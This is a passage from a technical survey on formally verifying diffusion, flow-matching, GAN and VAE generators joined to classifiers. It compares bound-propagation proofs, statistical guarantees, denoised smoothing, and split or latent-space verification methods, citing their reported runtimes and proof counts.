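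A worst-case proof over that many noise values is impractical. If they all affected the margin equally, a box holding 99% of the draws would extend 5.7 standard deviations along each axis, and the average margin would have to be about 5,000 standard deviations above zero for the proof to succeed. The same calculation for one noisy 28×28 image gave 123 standard deviations. An engineer who wants a worst-case proof therefore has to use DDIM or fix the fresh noise in advance.

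Even 784 inputs are a lot when they vary widely, and just a few can make verification harder. Geng and colleagues compared a conditional GAN with a generator that has no latent noise. With the GAN, the computed sets of reachable states were 2 to 637 times as large, partly because the latent values changed background pixels irrelevant to the control task.

Many text-to-image systems reduce the number of inputs by denoising a compressed version of the image, a design described in *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). A VAE decoder turns the result into pixels at the end, so it appears only once in the unrolled network. Stable Diffusion compresses the 786,432 pixel values of a 512×512 colour image to 16,384 values, which is still far more than the four or five inputs of the GAN benchmarks.

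The denoiser is usually a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image in stages and enlarges it again, with direct connections between stages of the same size. It often includes attention and smooth activations. Its normalization layers divide by a standard deviation computed from their own input, so the verifier has to bound a quotient whose numerator and denominator both vary. The verifier has to approximate the attention, activations and normalization again in every copy of the denoiser.

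With a verifier such as CROWN, running time grows roughly with the square of the number of denoising steps. CROWN works backwards from each layer to the input, so to bound a neuron in the tenth copy of the denoising network, it has to pass through all ten copies. Fifty steps therefore take roughly 2,500 times as much work as one. Unrolling a control loop with a GAN generator already became computationally demanding at three steps.

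### How the bounds widen

The noisy image x_t enters each step twice, once directly and once through the denoiser. On the direct path, a DDIM step multiplies x_t by √(a_{t−1}/a_t), which is slightly more than 1. Over the whole chain, these factors multiply to 1/√a_T, or about 157 for a common 1,000-step noise schedule. The pixels stay within normal limits only because the denoiser's output, E(x_t, t), cancels this growth. A verifier that does not track how E(x_t, t) depends on x_t cannot account for this cancellation.

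The vehicle that steered by u = −x had the same problem. It moved towards the centre, but separate bounds on x and u could not rule out that it was moving away. Linear bounds would have been exact because u is a linear function of x.

A real denoiser is not linear, so linear bounds lose precision too. Suppose, for illustration, that each step makes the bounds 10% wider relative to the true range. After 50 steps they are

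1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117

times too wide.

Bounds that are 117 times too wide can still be useful if the true range has become very small. If the true range contracts by 10% at each step, it ends at 0.5% of its original width. The computed bounds shrink by a factor of 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 per step and end at 61% of the original width. The bounds shrink at any step where the contraction more than offsets the added looseness.

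Contraction occurs where the denoiser moves different noise vectors towards the same image. It can't occur everywhere, because the generator has to make different images from different noise. Suppose each training image is a single pixel, and half are −1 and half are 1. An ideal deterministic sampler maps all positive noise to 1 and all negative noise to −1. The latent region from 0.5 to 1.5 contracts almost to a point, but the tiny region from −0.01 to 0.01 spreads out to both values. Contraction can therefore help verify a region that yields one kind of image, but a region that yields more than one kind may stretch greatly.

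Taking more, smaller steps does not always greatly increase how far denoising can stretch the distance between two inputs. George and colleagues show that if a change in x alters its rate of change by at most L times as much, a step of length Δt stretches distances by a factor of at most 1 + L·Δt. With L = 5 and a total length of 1, the maximum factor over all steps is 117 for 50 steps and 145 for 500, and it never exceeds e⁵, or about 148. However, the unrolled network is still ten times as long with 500 steps as with 50.

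L can be very large for trained denoisers. *STEP* (2026) computed theoretical limits of this kind for a diffusion policy, which generates a robot's movements by denoising. The limits were large and could not show that the denoising steps converge, so *STEP* measured how errors decayed in experiments.

Such limits are loose partly because they cover every possible path. *Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026) bounds how far errors in the denoiser can push a robot off course. The limit on the error at each step was 15.4 over all paths, but between 1.2 and 2.1 along particular ones. Using the limit for each path cut the guaranteed maximum deviation from about 30 metres to 3 in typical cases, and from 207 metres to 17 in the worst. The paper attributes another factor of about ten in looseness to the Lipschitz method, which tracks the size of an error but not its direction.

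Training can also encourage contraction, where nearby sampling paths draw together. *Contractive Diffusion Policies* (2026) does this to make robots more reliable. Contraction should make verification easier too, but an image generator that contracted everywhere would lose variety.

### A proof for six steps

Giacomarra and colleagues proved properties of complete denoising chains that plan paths. In place of a classifier, they attached a handwritten rule checker that returns 1 if the path obeys a rule and 0 otherwise. One rule required a vehicle to keep a safe distance from maze walls throughout its path. This is the composed property C(G(z)) = c, with the rule checker as C.

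They trained the model as a DDPM and generated paths with DDIM, which adds no random noise at the intermediate steps. Plain interval bounds were too loose to be useful, so they used CROWN's linear bounds. They first tried to verify a box extending 0.01 in each direction from a promising latent vector, then widened it by 0.005 at a time until the proof failed.

One check took about 120 minutes for a diffusion model and two minutes for a GAN. By the rough T² rule, six copies of a network take 36 times as long as one, which could explain much of the difference, though the models also differed in design and number of latent values. If the rule held for longer chains, a check of 50 steps would take almost six days. It may take longer, since Giacomarra and colleagues report that the time grows exponentially with the model's complexity and the number of latent values.

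Verifying the diffusion models required simplifying them. They used only six denoising steps, and each path was shortened to about 16 positions in two dimensions, which took roughly 30 noise values. The rules were also relaxed. With these changes, diffusion models were verified on three of the four tasks. The fourth, a drone flying through a city in three dimensions, needed more latent values and more denoising steps, and could not be run.

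The verified boxes also probably contain very little of the latent distribution's probability. With 30 latent values, a box extending 0.05 in each direction from the origin holds about 10⁻⁴² of a standard normal distribution. If the generator stands in for a camera, a proof over that box would cover almost none of the images it makes.

### A single step of a flow-matching model

Flow matching is closely related to diffusion. The network learns a velocity v(x, t) that carries noise towards data along a path, and the program follows it in small steps:

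x_{t+Δt} = x_t + Δt · v(x_t, t).

The sampler uses Euler's method to solve a differential equation. It adds no new noise, so its output is a deterministic function of the starting point.

*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) passes zonotopes through a small flow-matching policy for a robot arm. The policy starts from 32 numbers that summarize the camera images, rather than from noise, as most flow-matching models do. It maps them to a vector of 512 values, applies the flow, and decodes the result into ten actions of seven numbers each. The calculation does not include the large image encoder.

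The method is sound for any number of Euler steps. It tracks the link between x and v(x), which avoids the precision lost by bounding them separately. In the experiments, however, the policy used only one step, with ReLUs in place of its smooth activations and batch normalization in place of layer normalization. After training, batch normalization uses fixed averages, so it is an affine map that a verifier can represent exactly.

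Even with one step, the bounds were loose unless training had prepared the network for verification. Huang and colleagues compared the width of the bounds with the largest change a strong attack could produce from the same set of inputs. For policies trained in three other ways, including adversarial training, the bounds were more than 500 times as wide as that change. When training also penalized wide bounds, the median ratio fell to 16. These ratios may overstate the looseness, because the true range lies between the attack's result and the bounds. Still, they suggest that an ordinary denoiser would be hard to verify.

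The proof did not cover the encoder, so the final guarantee for camera movements is statistical. For each of 200 starting situations, the team shifted the camera at random by up to one millimetre and one degree along each axis and recorded the largest change in the robot's actions. With at least 99% probability, the largest change in a new situation will not exceed the second-largest of these 200 results. In the median run, the penalty on wide bounds reduced this limit from 0.191 to 0.111.

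### Verifying the differential equation

As its steps get smaller, deterministic denoising approaches an ordinary differential equation (ODE). An ODE whose rate of change is defined by a neural network is called a neural ODE. Reachability analysis bounds all the states that a neural ODE can reach from a given starting region, so in principle it could bound every image that a diffusion model makes from a latent region.

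This analysis can still handle only networks far smaller than image denoisers. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, tried it on a neural ODE with three hidden layers of 256 neurons that planned a vehicle's path. The computed bounds grew without limit, although the simulated paths stayed close together. Nath and colleagues call direct verification of diffusion and flow-matching planners with millions of neurons intractable. Giacomarra and colleagues' six-step planners are an exception only because they were kept so small.

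Verifying a long chain is manageable when each copy of the network is tiny and each step pulls states together. Nath and colleagues also verified a small controller that steers a drone along a fixed plan for 100 steps. Each step used a controller with 32 neurons and a learned model of the drone's motion with 192, for a total of 22,400 neurons in the unrolled network. The analysis took about a minute with the starting region divided into 25 parts. The controller pulls states together by constantly correcting deviations from the plan, but denoising steps may not have this effect. A diffusion model can supply the plan, but the proof treats the plan as fixed and does not cover the diffusion model.

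That experiment had a physical state of only six numbers. With a state of 12 numbers and a controller of 16 neurons, the same method took 36 minutes for 100 steps. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixel values, and the denoiser can change all of them at every step.

### Reducing the number of steps

Distillation is a more practical way to remove the repetition. It trains a second network, the student, to produce in one pass roughly what the diffusion model produces in many. The composed network then contains one copy of the student followed by the classifier, as with a GAN. Adversarial diffusion distillation (2023) generates images in one to four steps. *Flow2GAN* (2025) combines flow matching with GAN training to generate audio in a few steps.

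By the T² rule, cutting 50 steps to four reduces the work by a factor of about 150, and cutting them to one reduces it by a factor of 2,500. The gain in precision could be just as important. With the assumed 10% loss per step, the bounds would be 1.5 times too wide after four steps, compared with 117 times after 50.

Even a single pass through a large U-Net can still be too much for a verifier to handle. A distilled student often keeps its teacher's design, including the attention and normalization layers, and takes a full-sized noise vector as input. For pixel-based models, this means one latent value per pixel value, a problem that normalizing flows share. Some samplers with two or more steps also add fresh noise between steps, which would again give the verifier extra inputs. A one-step student with ReLUs, batch normalization and a short latent vector would be much easier to verify, but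 it might produce worse images.

The proof covers only the student's images, as with Katz and colleagues' simplified copy of their GAN, so it matters more that those images match the camera's than that they match the diffusion model's. No published study seems to have verified a distilled image generator together with a classifier.

### Guarantees from samples

Sampling doesn't require unrolling the network and works equally well with DDIM and DDPM. If 3,000 random images produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound holds for any number of denoising steps, but more steps make the test slower. With 50 steps, the test needs 150,000 passes through the denoiser, or 25 minutes at ten milliseconds per pass. With 1,000 steps, it needs three million passes, or a little over eight hours.

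*ProTIP* (2024) uses statistical tests to estimate how often a small random change to the prompt alters a text-to-image model's output. Because one prompt can produce many different images, it generates sets of images from the original and altered prompts and tests whether their distributions differ. To save time, it stops each test as soon as the result is clear. Of the eight robustness papers in Zhang and colleagues' survey, it is the only one the survey classifies as verification. Most of the others search for failures. *ProTIP* measures the generator's stability, so an engineer would need a different test to find out whether a downstream classifier labels the images correctly.

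*Certify, Then Select* (2026) gives a probabilistic safety guarantee for a robot with a diffusion policy by checking the actions the policy proposes. The system samples several action sequences, carries out the first one that passes the check, and uses a backup manoeuvre if none does. The denoiser can be any size because the check applies only to its output. A classifier can't discard inputs the way the robot discards dangerous plans, because it has to handle whatever image the camera takes.

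A diffusion model can also be used to produce a guarantee about something else. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained one to recognize the states that a physical system can reach. They add noise to a state and measure how well the denoiser estimates that noise. A large error suggests that the system can't reach the state. They use separate simulation data to set an error threshold. With 80% confidence, the probability that this threshold excludes a reachable state is at most 0.1% at each moment.

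The method worked for a chemical simulation with 8,192 values per state, far beyond the size of any diffusion model with a deterministic proof. But the guarantee comes from the simulation data and would hold even with a poor denoiser, which would only enlarge the set of supposedly reachable states. The result is therefore not evidence that a verifier can analyze a denoiser of that size.

### Denoised smoothing

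Some of the best-known certificates involving diffusion models concern small changes to a single image. They come from denoised smoothing, which uses a diffusion model to protect a classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) made the approach practical with ready-made diffusion models.

1. Take the image to be classified and add normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
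2. Find the diffusion step t with the same proportion of noise, which satisfies σ² = (1 − a_t)/a_t, and rescale the noisy image by √a_t.
3. Estimate the clean image x̂_0 with a single pass through the denoiser, and classify it.
4. Repeat with fresh noise many times and return the most common label.

If that label has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, no change to the image smaller than

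R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. R is the straight-line distance between the two images, treated as long vectors of pixel values, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. With σ = 0.5 and p = 84%, R is about 0.5. Because the program estimates p from samples, the certificate holds with high probability and not with certainty.

The method treats the denoiser and classifier as a black box, and its guarantee follows from the added noise, so it needs no bounds on the denoiser and the networks can be any size. Carlini and colleagues certified 71% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a radius of 0.5. A year later, *DiffSmooth* (2023) raised the best certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 from 36% to 53%.

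These figures can't be compared with proofs for a composed network, which cover every image the diffusion model generates from a latent region. In denoised smoothing, the diffusion model cleans an existing image, and the certificate covers a ball of pixel values around that image. The certificate also applies to the classifier combined with the noise, denoiser and majority vote, not to the classifier alone.

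The ball is small compared with the ordinary variation between photographs. A 256×256 colour image has 196,608 pixel values, so a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over them alters each by less than a third of one grey level on the usual 256-level scale. A photograph of the same car in fog, or from a metre further back, lies far outside the ball.

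## Can a hard generator be replaced or bypassed?

Engineers can sometimes avoid taking a proof about generated images through the whole generator by starting at a layer inside the classifier, verifying the generator and classifier separately, or training a generator that is easier to analyze. One of these methods cut the average proof time from 7–35 seconds to under 3 seconds, but most prove a slightly different property from C(G(z)) = c.

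### Starting inside the classifier

An image classifier C can be split into its early layers F, which turn an image x into a vector of features, and its last layers H, which turn the features into a label, so that C(x) = H(F(x)). A verifier that analyzes a generator followed by C has to track a short latent vector as it expands into thousands of pixels, which F then reduces to perhaps a few hundred features. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) skips the pixel stage.

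They attach a small invertible network E, the encoding head, to the features, and put a decoder after it. F, E and the decoder together form an autoencoder, usually a VAE, which learns to reproduce the input image. E has as many outputs as inputs, and a single fully connected layer was usually enough. Its inverse turns any latent vector back into features, so the property becomes

for every z in Z: H(E⁻¹(z)) = c.

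The verifier analyzes only E⁻¹ and H, so the decoder can be any depth. The decoder is used only to help train E and to turn counterexamples into pictures.

If the latent vector E(F(x)) of a real image x lies in Z, then E⁻¹ recovers F(x) exactly, so C(x) = H(F(x)) = c. A running system could compute E(F(x)) for each camera image and check whether the proof applies to that image.

However, the proof no longer covers the images that the decoder makes from Z, because encoding a decoded image may not return the original latent vector. The proof also doesn't check F. If F gives a photograph of a woman almost the same features as a photograph of a man, both latent vectors may lie in a region where the classifier provably outputs "man". The classifier would then misclassify the woman even though the proof is valid.

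### Time and image quality

Hanspal and Lomuscio compared their method with the usual approach of joining a full decoder to the classifier. The table shows their results for a network that predicts gender from 64×64 celebrity photographs. Each of the 100 queries covers a latent segment along which a head flips from one side to the other. FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how much the statistics of the decoder's images differ from those of real images, so lower is better.

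| Network analyzed | Activations | FID | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder and classifier | 5,000 | 219 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| Deeper decoder and classifier | 27,000 | 107 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| ResNet-18 decoder and classifier | 200,000 | 90 | 0 | 42 | 58 | none |
| Inverse head (32 values) and last layers | 64 | 114 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
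| Inverse head (392 values) and last layers | 1,300 | 102 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |

The gap was similar for 128×128 photographs and a classifier with 72,000 ReLUs. With the encoding head, the verifier proved 95 or 96 of the 100 queries in 0.4 to 1.9 seconds each. With the two smaller decoders, it proved 59 and 66, taking 33 to 35 seconds each. With the largest decoder, it proved none. The encoding head also worked with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 classifiers of faces, traffic signs and rendered objects, where the verifier proved 92 to 96 of 100 queries in 1.9 to 4.7 seconds each.

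The higher number of proofs is only partly a gain in efficiency. Each row of the table has its own latent space, so the "same" segment covers different images or features in each row. The verifier found 39 counterexamples with the small decoder and one with the 32-value head, so the second property was easier to satisfy as well as quicker to check. With the 32-value head, the verifier analyzed only 64 activations, and F did most of the classifier's computation outside the proof. Splitting the classifier earlier puts more of it inside the proof but requires a longer latent vector.

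A counterexample found this way may also fail once the decoder turns it into an image. Only 34% of the counterexamples for faces still fooled the full classifier after decoding, compared with 70% for clothing and 85% for traffic signs. A short gradient search starting from the failed ones raised these figures to 100%, 96% and 92%.

Most of the successes involve segments, which are too thin for the run-time check because it would need a region with some width in every direction. When Hanspal and Lomuscio let all 32 latent values vary, they could prove robustness only up to a distance of 0.01, and for fewer than 10% of the queries.

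The method also needs features that contain enough information to rebuild the image. The last layers of a classifier may discard everything irrelevant to the label, in which case the engineer has to split the network earlier or retrain it.

### A classifier that reads the latent vector

If the classifier takes the latent vector as its input, the verifier doesn't need an inverse. *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents AuditAI, a framework that uses classifiers of this kind. An encoder turns the image into a latent vector. The generator reproduces the image from this vector, and five fully connected layers predict the label from it. A proof over a latent region involves only those five layers, so the generator can be very large. The generators were BigBiGAN for ImageNet photographs, StyleGAN for faces and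 towers, and PGGAN for chest X-rays.

They also trained the five layers to be verifiable. For each training image, a method called CROWN-IBP computes bounds on the score of every label over a region of radius ε around the image's latent vector. The training loss combines the lower bound for the correct label with the upper bounds for all the others, and penalizes the network if a wrong label could win in that worst case. The first five passes through the data are ordinary training, and the next 95 include this penalty. Training took seven or eight hours per radius on one graphics processor.

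The next table gives the verified error, the share of test images for which the bounds failed to prove the correct label. The radii are percentages of a reference value that Bharadhwaj and colleagues chose for each dataset.

| Task | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | 2% | 12% | 24% | 43% |
| Eyeglasses, with varying head pose | 1% | 20% | 37% | 48% |
| 100 classes of ImageNet | 20% | 51% | 57% | 89% |

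As the radius grew, proofs became rarer and the generated images less realistic. Bharadhwaj and colleagues showed people pairs of X-rays, one real and one generated, and asked which was real. Up to the 50% radius, people did little better than chance. At twice the reference radius, they were right more than 70% of the time, and the verified error for pneumonia was 51%.

The proof applies only to classifiers built around such an encoder. An existing classifier that reads pixels directly doesn't compute the shared latent vector, so the engineer would have to replace that classifier. The encoder remains outside the proof, as F does in Hanspal and Lomuscio's method. If fog moves an image's latent vector out of the verified region, the proof doesn't cover the foggy image.

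One experiment estimated how far the guarantee carries over to real changes by altering the brightness of images directly, without the generator. Of 1,000 images certified at the smallest radius, a check based on CROWN-IBP flagged 96 as open to attack. The true number may be lower, since loose bounds can flag images that aren't vulnerable.

For each latent value, AuditAI also gives users a range within which they can rely on the classifier. It calculates this range from averages and standard deviations over the training images. A new image can therefore fall inside the range without being close to any latent vector that a proof covers.

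### Splitting the proof in two

Another approach keeps the generator and the classifier as they are but never analyzes them together. The engineer chooses an intermediate set I of images and proves two statements:

for every z in Z: G(z) is in I,

for every x in I: C(x) = c.

Together the two proofs imply C(G(z)) = c for every z in Z, which is the full guarantee. Each proof needs less memory than a joint one, and the first can be reused for several classifiers. The difficulty is that I usually contains images that G can't make, as in the three-pixel example.

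*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a tool that automates this kind of splitting and shrinks the intermediate set when it is too large. CoVeNN works with an existing verifier.

1. Cut the network into parts, preferably where few values pass from one layer to the next.
2. Use the verifier to compute a box that contains every output of the first part, and try to prove the property for the second part on that box.
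3. If the proof fails, search for the largest and smallest outputs that the first part actually produces. This gives a smaller box that is probably too small to be valid.
4. Guess a box between the two and ask the verifier to prove it. If the verifier can prove only a somewhat wider box, use that one, and try the second part again.

In their example, two neurons pass values between the parts. The first box allows values in [−5, 5] and [−10, 10], which is too wide for the second proof. The search finds outputs in [−2, 2] and [−4, 4], so the tool tries the wider bounds [−3, 3] and [−5, 5]. The verifier can prove only [−4, 4] and [−7, 7], but these bounds are narrow enough to prove the property.

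CoVeNN proved 95 of 140 problems, while NeuralSAT, the best verifier without splitting, proved 14. Without steps 3 and 4, CoVeNN proved 45. Memory accounts for much of the gain. The ordinary verifiers often exhausted the graphics card's 24 gigabytes of memory, whereas CoVeNN proved 13 of 20 properties of a classifier with 110 layers and about a million neurons. But CoVeNN can't refute a property, so it returns only "proved" or "unknown".

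Three of the seven networks were small VAEs with 43,000 to 86,000 neurons. CoVeNN proved 44 of their 60 properties, compared with three for NeuralSAT. But Duong and colleagues verified each VAE as a whole autoencoder, from input image to reconstruction. The properties required the reconstruction to stay close to the original when each pixel changes slightly. None of them covered a latent region or a classifier after the decoder.

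An autoencoder is also a favourable case because a cut at its narrow middle layer loses little. A generator joined to a classifier is wide at the image. The colour braking system, for example, has five inputs but 3,072 pixel values. A cut at a narrower layer inside the classifier might lose less, but the first part would then contain the generator and much of the classifier.

The same trade-off would arise in a diffusion model. Cutting the chain after every denoising step would make the work grow linearly with the number of steps instead of quadratically. But each cut would discard the links between all the pixel values, and these losses would accumulate. No published study seems to have tried this.

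### A split proof with a noise generator

The split proof in *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) includes a generator, but one that makes noise rather than images. The system is a radio link that compresses an image to between 16 and 64 numbers. The receiver rebuilds the image from these numbers and classifies it. An attacker uses the generator, which has three layers and 32 neurons, to add noise to the numbers in transit. The generator is trained partly as a GAN so that the noise looks natural.

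Mixed-integer programming finds the lowest and highest value of each noise component. It can include a limit on the noise's power, a quadratic constraint that standard bound-propagation verifiers can't handle directly. A verifier then checks the encoder, decoder and classifier for all noise in the resulting box. Because the box contains noise the generator can't produce, the method reports a counterexample only after finding a generator input that causes the same failure. Of 600 properties, the method proved 263 and found counterexamples to 291.

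With NeuralSAT as the verifier, the method proved 150 of 300 properties when the compressed vector had 16 values, 13 when it had 32 and one when it had 64. Between 16 and 64 values, the number of timeouts rose from 45 to 205, while the number of counterexamples fell only slightly, from 105 to 94. Le and colleagues conclude that short vectors are more secure, but the results are better evidence that longer vectors are harder to verify than that they are easier to attack.

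The proofs also start from small regions of the generator's input space. For clothing images, each property covers inputs whose 16 values all lie in the same tenth of their range. The ten regions together contain about 10⁻¹⁵ of all possible inputs, though the noise boxes may also cover outputs generated from other inputs.

### Bounding the image by a Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant gives a quick way to choose the intermediate set. If the image changes by at most L per unit of change in the latent vector, every image generated from a latent region of radius r lies within L·r of the image generated from the region's centre. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2021) computes upper bounds on L by passing zonotopes forwards through the generator and then backwards through its derivatives. It measures the change in the latent vector by the largest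 absolute change in any component, and the change in the image by the sum of absolute changes over all pixels.

For generators of handwritten digits and a latent radius of 0.05, each bound took less than four seconds to compute. The smallest VAE decoder had a bound of 681, so its output can change by at most 681 × 0.05 ≈ 34 in total. The classifier would have to withstand any change up to that size, such as 34 of the 784 pixels turning from black to white. The limit on the total change was 328 for the largest fully connected decoder and about 21,700 for a DCGAN. The pixels of a 28×28 image can't change by more than 784 in total if their values run from 0 to 1, so the intermediate set for the DCGAN would exclude nothing.

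Jordan and Dimakis think the bounds rise with network size both because larger generators are more sensitive and because the bounds get looser. Their bound for the DCGAN was still 55 times tighter than that of Fast-Lip, the only earlier method they found that could handle networks of this kind and size.

### Training an easier generator

Replacing the generator with a smaller one leaves the composed property the same, except that it now applies to the smaller generator's images. Katz and colleagues did this with their runway GAN, and few-step distillation would do it for a diffusion model. The main concern is how much the replacement reduces image quality.

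Hanspal and Lomuscio's three joined decoders provide the clearest measurements. On the smaller photographs, moving from the small decoder to the deeper one halved the FID, from 219 to 107. Proofs took about three times as long, but the verifier proved slightly more queries. The ResNet-18 decoder lowered the FID only to 90, and the verifier proved nothing. On the larger photographs, the same three decoders had FIDs of 264, 223 and 124, and the verifier proved 59, 66 and 0 queries. Better images did not steadily reduce the number of proofs, but the verifier could not prove any queries with the best decoder on either set of photographs. These results come from only one verifier, VeriNet, on ordinary processors, so today's leading tools might prove more.

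A milder change is to replace smooth activations with ReLUs, as Yuan and colleagues and Toledo and colleagues did. The benefit may be small for tools that accept sigmoids, since Wu and colleagues lost more precision to the ReLUs than to the sigmoids. No one seems to have published both verification time and image quality for the same generator before and after such a change.

Training can also reduce the number of unstable neurons. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) describes a training method that kept more than half of one network's neurons stable at a radius where competing methods left almost none. Verification was generally faster, and more properties could be proved. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) points out that such training changes the network, so the proof doesn't apply to the original. It proposes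 finding neurons that become stable within each subproblem during the search, which leaves the network unchanged.

Stability can restrict a generator more than a classifier. If every ReLU in a generator with an affine output layer were stable over the latent region, the generator would be affine there and could only fade one image into another. Realistic movement needs some unstable neurons, and a wider region needs more of them. No study seems to have trained an image generator for stability and measured both stability and image quality, so it is unknown how quickly quality falls as stability rises.

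Limiting the Lipschitz constant L has a similar problem. Dividing the weights of the generator's first layer by ten divides L by ten, but the latent region must then be ten times as wide to contain the same images, so the verifier's task is unchanged. A limit on L helps only if it removes sharp changes that aren't needed to generate the images, such as the narrow spikes of bad images that Wong and Kolter describe. If it also removes necessary changes, the generator loses variety. Here too, no one seems to have measured both proof time and image quality.
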